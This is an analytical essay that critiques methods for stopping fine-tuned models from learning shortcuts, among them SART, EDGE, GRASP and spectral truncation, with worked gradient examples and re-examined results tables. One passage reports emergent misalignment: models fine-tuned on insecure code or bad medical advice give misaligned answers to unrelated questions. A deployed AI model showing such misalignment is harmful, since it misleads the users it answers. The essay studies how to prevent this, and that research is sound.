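SART needs a small validation set on which the shortcut doesn't work. The algorithm computes the average gradient on this set, $g_V$, and the cosine similarity, $A(s)$, between it and the gradient of each training example, $g_s$. A low cosine means that training on the example does little to reduce the validation loss. SART also measures how much of the example's gradient comes from the tokens of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it:

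$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer or reasoning}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}$$

Cao and colleagues expect this share, $R$, to be high when the model is learning the answer instead of how to work it out. But $R$ also depends on the length of the reasoning. If the answer is one token with a gradient norm of 10 and each reasoning token has a norm of 1, $R$ is 0.67 with 5 reasoning tokens and 0.17 with 50.

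ShortcutScore combines the two measurements. With the settings used in the main experiments, the score and the resulting example weight are

$$S(s) = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A(s)) + \max(0,\ R(s) - 0.5), \qquad w(s) = e^{-3S(s)}$$

An example with a cosine of 0.1 and an answer share of 0.7 scores 0.4, which gives it a weight of 0.30.

Because a weight can't change a gradient's direction, SART also corrects the gradients themselves. If the cosine is below 0.3, it applies the projection

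$$g_s' = g_s - \gamma\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\lVert g_V\rVert^2}\, g_V$$

with $\gamma = 1$ in the main experiments. If the answer share is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer tokens. Cao and colleagues also describe a minimax procedure that is supposed to find the harmful direction without hand-set thresholds, but their reported settings still include both thresholds.

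### Results on three synthetic tasks

The test used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each of the three tasks had 2,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test examples. In the addition task, the model had to decide whether $a + b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether $a$ is at least 5. In the compliance task, the answer depended on a company's margin and debt, and the shortcut was its revenue. The third task was about causes, and the shortcut was a correlation.

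In the training data, 70 per cent of examples followed the shortcut rule and 30 per cent followed the true rule. The validation and test data followed only the true rule. Robustness is accuracy on test questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows averages over the three tasks. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures how well a method identified the shortcut examples.

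| Method | Accuracy | Robustness | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.8% | 19.4% | – |
| Confidence filter | 74.7% | 54.6% | 0.69 |
| Influence filtering | 76.0% | 47.7% | – |
| SART, weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% | 0.85 |
| SART, gradient correction only | 73.5% | 40.5% | 0.82 |
| SART, both | 92.5% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

The confidence filter trains the model briefly, then deletes every example whose label the model predicts with more than 90 per cent confidence. Influence filtering deletes the examples that influence functions rate as harmful. The robustness of both methods varied widely between tasks. The confidence filter scored 26.6 per cent on addition and 68.4 per cent on compliance, while influence filtering scored 50.4 per cent on addition and 23.6 per cent on compliance. SART's lowest robustness on any task was 78.8 per cent.

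The size of SART's advantage is uncertain because the paper reports different results for the same settings. Robustness was 87.9 per cent in the main experiment but 74.2 per cent in a search over 80 combinations of settings, where these settings performed best. The lower figure would still be well ahead of both filters.

### Detection does not explain the gain

The confidence filter uses neither gradients nor clean data, yet it identified shortcut examples slightly better than full SART, which contradicts the claim that filters can't find them. Better detection did not always bring better robustness, since using only the weights gave the highest F1 but lower robustness than either filter.

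None of these F1 scores is impressive. If the examples to be found are the 70 per cent that follow the shortcut rule, flagging the whole dataset would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, which is better than either full SART or the confidence filter. SART's threshold may be part of the problem. Cao and colleagues report that the cosines were mostly negative for shortcut examples and clustered around zero for the others, so nearly all examples of both kinds fell below the threshold of 0.3.

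Cao and colleagues accept that detection was no better and credit the gradient correction instead. The correction alone raised robustness only slightly more than the weights alone, but the combination raised it by 68.5 points, compared with 41.8 for the sum of the separate gains. The researchers attribute this to the weights controlling the size of an update and the projection controlling its direction. That could be true, but the experiment's labels and validation set could also have produced much of the gain.

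### Wrong labels in the training data

The argument for SART is about examples with correct labels, but many labels in this test were probably wrong. If the shortcut rule supplied 70 per cent of them, 7 + 1 could be labelled "at least 10" because 7 is at least 5. With numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9, the two rules give different labels for 25 of the 100 possible pairs, so about 17.5 per cent of the labels would be wrong. On the compliance task, the figure would be 35 per cent if the company's features were independent and evenly distributed.

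Cao and colleagues probably did not choose the 70 per cent from examples on which both rules agree, which would have allowed all the labels to be correct. If they had, the other 600 examples would include about 150 sums on which the shortcut fails, each with the right answer. Only 25 different sums of this kind exist, so the model should have learned them easily in 40 passes over the data, but after plain training it got only 3.2 per cent of such questions right.

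This reasoning assumes single-digit numbers, which fits the results. A model that always followed the shortcut would get 75 of the 100 sums right, and plain training had an accuracy of 77.6 per cent. (Cao and colleagues describe the accuracy questions as ones on which the shortcut works, but a model that followed it would then score close to 100 per cent.)

The addition task differs from the refund ticket because some of its training labels are wrong. The shortcut would predict 92.5 per cent of the labels and the true rule only 82.5 per cent, so a model would fit the data better by using the shortcut. A filter that looks for wrong labels would also have some to find.

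### The value of 500 clean examples

SART's validation set contains 500 examples that follow the true rule, nearly as many as the 600 in the training data. Plain training and the confidence filter don't use the validation set. If the addition task has only 100 possible questions, 500 random examples would cover about 99 of them, so the validation set would contain nearly every test question.

An older experiment shows how much such data can be worth. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, weighted each training example by how well its gradient agreed with the gradient on a clean validation set:

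$$w_i \propto \max(0,\ g_i \cdot g_V)$$

"Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning" weights each training example by an estimate of how one training step on it would change the validation loss. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 40 per cent of the labels to a single class. With 10 clean images per class, the method raised accuracy from 59.5 to 86.7 per cent. However, fine-tuning the model trained on the bad labels on the same 100 clean images gave 82.8 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require weighting.

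They also tested random weights as a control. When the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, ordinary training gave 68.0 per cent, random weights 86.1 and their method 86.9. Random weights apparently made it harder for the model to memorise wrong labels. Since SART's data probably had many wrong labels too, its weights might help partly for the same reason.

Cao and colleagues report neither control. They do mention that a "meta-reweighting" method performed about as badly as plain training, but they leave it out of their results table and don't explain how they ran it. If it used the validation set as Ren and colleagues did, clean examples alone were not enough. The simplest missing comparison is to add the 500 examples to the training data, or to fine-tune the filtered model on them.

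### When a validation gradient can find a shortcut

The two-feature model shows what a validation gradient can detect. Its shortcut equals the label in 90 of the 100 training examples. Now add a validation set in which it does so only half the time. As before, a step on a matching example moves the weights along $(1, 1)$, and a step on an exception moves them along $(1, -1)$. The sizes of these steps are

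$$s_+ = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w_1 + w_2}}, \qquad s_- = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w_1 - w_2}}$$

The average step on the validation set is then proportional to $(s_+ + s_-,\ s_+ - s_-)$.

When both weights are zero, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are both 0.5, so the validation step points along $(1, 0)$. Its cosine with either kind of training step is 0.71, so comparing gradients can't yet separate the two kinds of examples, even though the validation set contains no shortcut.

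When the weights reach $(1, 1)$, $s_+$ is 0.12 and $s_-$ is 0.5. The validation step is now proportional to $(0.62, -0.38)$, because the model has started to rely on the shortcut and would do better relying on it less. The cosine is 0.23 for matching examples and 0.97 for exceptions, so SART's threshold of 0.3 separates them. Detection therefore works only after the model has partly learned the shortcut. Later updates can still reduce the shortcut's weight, but scores computed on the original model would miss the shortcut.

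### A projection that removes the useful part

SART's projection makes matters worse in this example. The part of $(1, 1)$ that lies along the validation step is about $(0.28, -0.17)$, and it is the only part that would have lowered the validation loss. Subtracting it leaves $(0.72, 1.17)$, which strengthens the true feature less than before and the shortcut more.

The table gives the total update from all 100 training examples when the weights are $(1, 1)$, omitting the learning rate. In the last row, the example weights average 1.

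| Method | True feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| SART, weights only | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| SART, projection only | 12.7 | 7.6 |
| SART, weights and projection | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Ren and colleagues' weights | 37.1 | −29.0 |

SART's weights reduce the shortcut's share of the update, but its projection more than reverses that improvement. The weights in the last row do much better, even though they only scale whole examples. They give each exception about 18 times the weight of a matching example, enough to make the shortcut's weight fall. So developers don't always need to correct the direction of each gradient, as long as the data includes some exceptions and they have a suitable validation set.

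The projection formula comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), where it makes more sense. The method is meant to train one model on several tasks without letting progress on one undo progress on another. It applies the formula only when the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative. For example, the gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ have a dot product of −1. The formula changes $(1, 1)$ to $(0.6, 1.2)$, which is perpendicular to $(-2, 1)$, so a small step no longer raises the other task's loss. When the cosine is positive, the method leaves both gradients alone so that the tasks can help each other.

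SART applies the formula whenever the cosine is below 0.3. This removes a harmful component from gradients with negative cosines, as intended, and these were common in the experiments, but it removes a useful component from gradients with cosines between 0 and 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$, every corrected gradient is perpendicular to $g_V$, so a small step along it leaves the validation loss almost unchanged. If nearly all the examples were below the threshold, these updates should have taught the model very little about the true rule.

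Yet the model reached 92.5 per cent accuracy. The code used may differ from the printed equation, or the model may have learned through something the equation leaves out, such as reducing the answer tokens' gradient or the optimiser's rescaling of each update. Either way, the result isn't good evidence for the projection as Cao and colleagues describe it.

### EDGE, a projection that amounts to weighting

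In 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *EDGE*, proposed a method that doesn't need a validation gradient. It relies on the idea that models learn shortcuts early, so the examples a model already predicts well should reveal the shortcut most clearly. For each batch, EDGE computes the ordinary gradient $G$ and a second gradient $G'$ that emphasises those easy examples:

$$G = \sum_i g_i, \qquad G' = \sum_i p_i^{\,q}\, g_i$$

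Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a constant. EDGE treats the direction halfway between $G$ and $G'$ as the useful knowledge they share. It treats the part of $G'$ perpendicular to that direction as bias, and subtracts $\alpha$ times this part from $G$.

This looks like a correction of direction, but a little algebra turns it into a set of example weights. The perpendicular part of $G'$ is

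$$G'_{\text{bias}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G' - \frac{\lVert G'\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}\,G\right)$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ times this from $G$ gives

$$G_{\text{EDGE}} = \sum_i \left[\,1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert G'\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert} - p_i^{\,q}\right)\right] g_i$$

The bracket is a single number for each example, so EDGE can't keep the useful part of a refund ticket's gradient while removing the shortcut. It gives easy examples slightly less weight and hard ones slightly more. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about the best value in its developers' tests, the weights of two examples in a batch differ by at most 0.25. In the two-feature model at $(1, 1)$, with $q = 1$, EDGE reduces the shortcut's update from 5.7 to 5.2. When both model weights are zero, EDGE has no effect because every example has the same $p_i$.

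The effects on text were small, about what one would expect from such mild weighting. On six tests of generalisation, two language models fine-tuned on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs used to test AFLite, scored between 0.1 points lower and 1.5 points higher with EDGE than with ordinary training. A simple method that weights each example by $1 - p_i$ improved the same scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

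EDGE helped more when the researchers planted a shortcut by adding "!!" mostly to pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent for RoBERTa, but only from 64.2 to 65.0 per cent for GPT-2. On the Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.2 to 85.5 per cent, a surprisingly large gain for such small changes in weight. A competing method that uses labels for the shortcut reached 87.5 per cent.

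### Blocking the strongest direction

Another approach looks for the shortcut in the weights of a model that has already learned it. A fine-tuning update to one weight matrix is itself a matrix, $\Delta W$, and a singular value decomposition writes it as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term responds to one input direction, $v_i$, by adding to one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$.

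Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the strongest term as the unwanted one. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the ordinary way and records $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, removing this pattern from the gradient $G$ at every step:

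$$G \leftarrow G - (u_1^{\top} G\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Like VETO, GRASP limits only what fine-tuning adds and leaves the base model's existing abilities intact. It works on the combined gradient, so individual examples don't need scores or labels, but it requires a second round of training.

For the strongest term to be the shortcut, every example must push the model in the same unwanted direction, and the task itself must be spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the term they find and the true shortcut is then at least

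$$1 - \frac{2\,\lVert \mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\,\sqrt{r}}$$

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\bar\alpha$ is the shortcut's average strength, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is the strength of the task's average gradient, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut is five times as strong as the task and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong and the task has only 4 directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

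The two-feature model shows how the method can fail on a simple task. Its first update is proportional to $(100, 80)$, a single direction made up mostly of the true feature, and GRASP would block all of it. Sorting tickets as urgent or not may also be too simple, while writing code or giving medical advice is more likely to satisfy the assumption.

GRASP worked best against emergent misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, or 4.0 per cent excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero. The model still learned to write insecure code, doing so 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9 per cent before any fine-tuning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned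 answers from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent and left performance on the medical task unchanged.

The third experiment is less convincing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70 per cent of them right-leaning, and had GPT-4o judge its answers.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning score on other political topics | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
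| Financial content, from 0 to 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning caused political drift and made the financial advice much worse, and GRASP moved both scores part of the way back to where they started. The GRASP paper presents this as less political drift with better financial advice, but training the model less might have done the same. The strongest term made up 63.4 per cent of the variance in this update, so blocking it removed a large part of what the model would have learned. An ordinary fine-tune, stopped early enough to match the GRASP model's political drift, would be a useful control.

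### Deleting the weakest directions

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tune all of a model's weights, decompose the update, and keep only the strongest 5 to 20 per cent of its terms, without retraining the model afterwards. They hypothesize that the strong terms capture the task, while the tail of weaker terms captures weaker regularities, including shortcuts.

They tested three models on four classification datasets. In CivilComments, for instance, comments that mention identity groups are often labelled toxic, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't. Deleting the tail reduced this gap by 23 to 68 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The abstract claims a fivefold reduction, which would be 80 per cent, more than any of these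 figures.

Keeping a random set of terms, or the weakest ones, worked less well on CivilComments, so the choice of terms matters. But deleting most of an update also moves a model back towards its original weights, which may have had less of the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of each improvement comes from this shift.

In an experiment on film reviews, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative review in the training data and to half of all reviews in the test data. The base model classified 88 per cent of the test reviews correctly, and the fine-tuned model 51 per cent. Keeping only 5 per cent of the update brought accuracy back to 87 per cent by undoing nearly all the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii say their hypothesis predicts this because the marker was the only thing to learn. However, the reviews still contained words of praise and criticism,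 so the result could equally show that a strong shortcut does not stay in the tail.

The method needs no labels to compute the truncation, but Sun and Troitskii chose how much to keep by finding the best cut-off for each model and dataset on evaluation data balanced between groups, which requires knowing the shortcut. They reported results on the same data, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

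GRASP and truncation could each be correct for the data they were tested on. Every insecure-code example came from the same kind of prompt, which could give the whole dataset one strong common direction, whereas only some comments mention an identity group. The type of fine-tuning also differed. Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA training did not reproduce the benefit of truncation, and GRASP's experiments all used LoRA. But a developer who doesn't know how strong a shortcut is can't tell whether to remove the strongest or the weakest directions of the update. Truncating the insecure-code model might keep the direction that GRASP blocks.

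### What the developers must already know

All of these methods replace a list of bad examples with some other source of information about the shortcut.

| Method | What the developers must have or assume |
|---|---|
| SART | Clean validation data on which the shortcut fails |
| EDGE | A shortcut that the model learns before the task |
| GRASP | A shortcut stronger than any single part of a varied task |
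| Spectral truncation | A shortcut in the weaker terms, and balanced data for choosing the cut-off |
| VETO | A version of the input that leaves out the real evidence |

SART's requirement is probably the easiest to meet for the support tickets. The company wouldn't have to know that "refund" is the problem if it could get carefully labeled tickets from another source where the word doesn't predict urgency. Holding back a tenth of its own tickets wouldn't work, because they would contain the same correlation.

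This can go badly wrong in the two-feature model if the shortcut matches the label in 90 per cent of the validation examples too. The validation step at zero weights then points along $(1, 0.8)$, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the matching examples and 0.11 with the exceptions. SART would flag the exceptions and reduce their weight to 0.57, although they are the only examples that teach the model not to rely on the shortcut.
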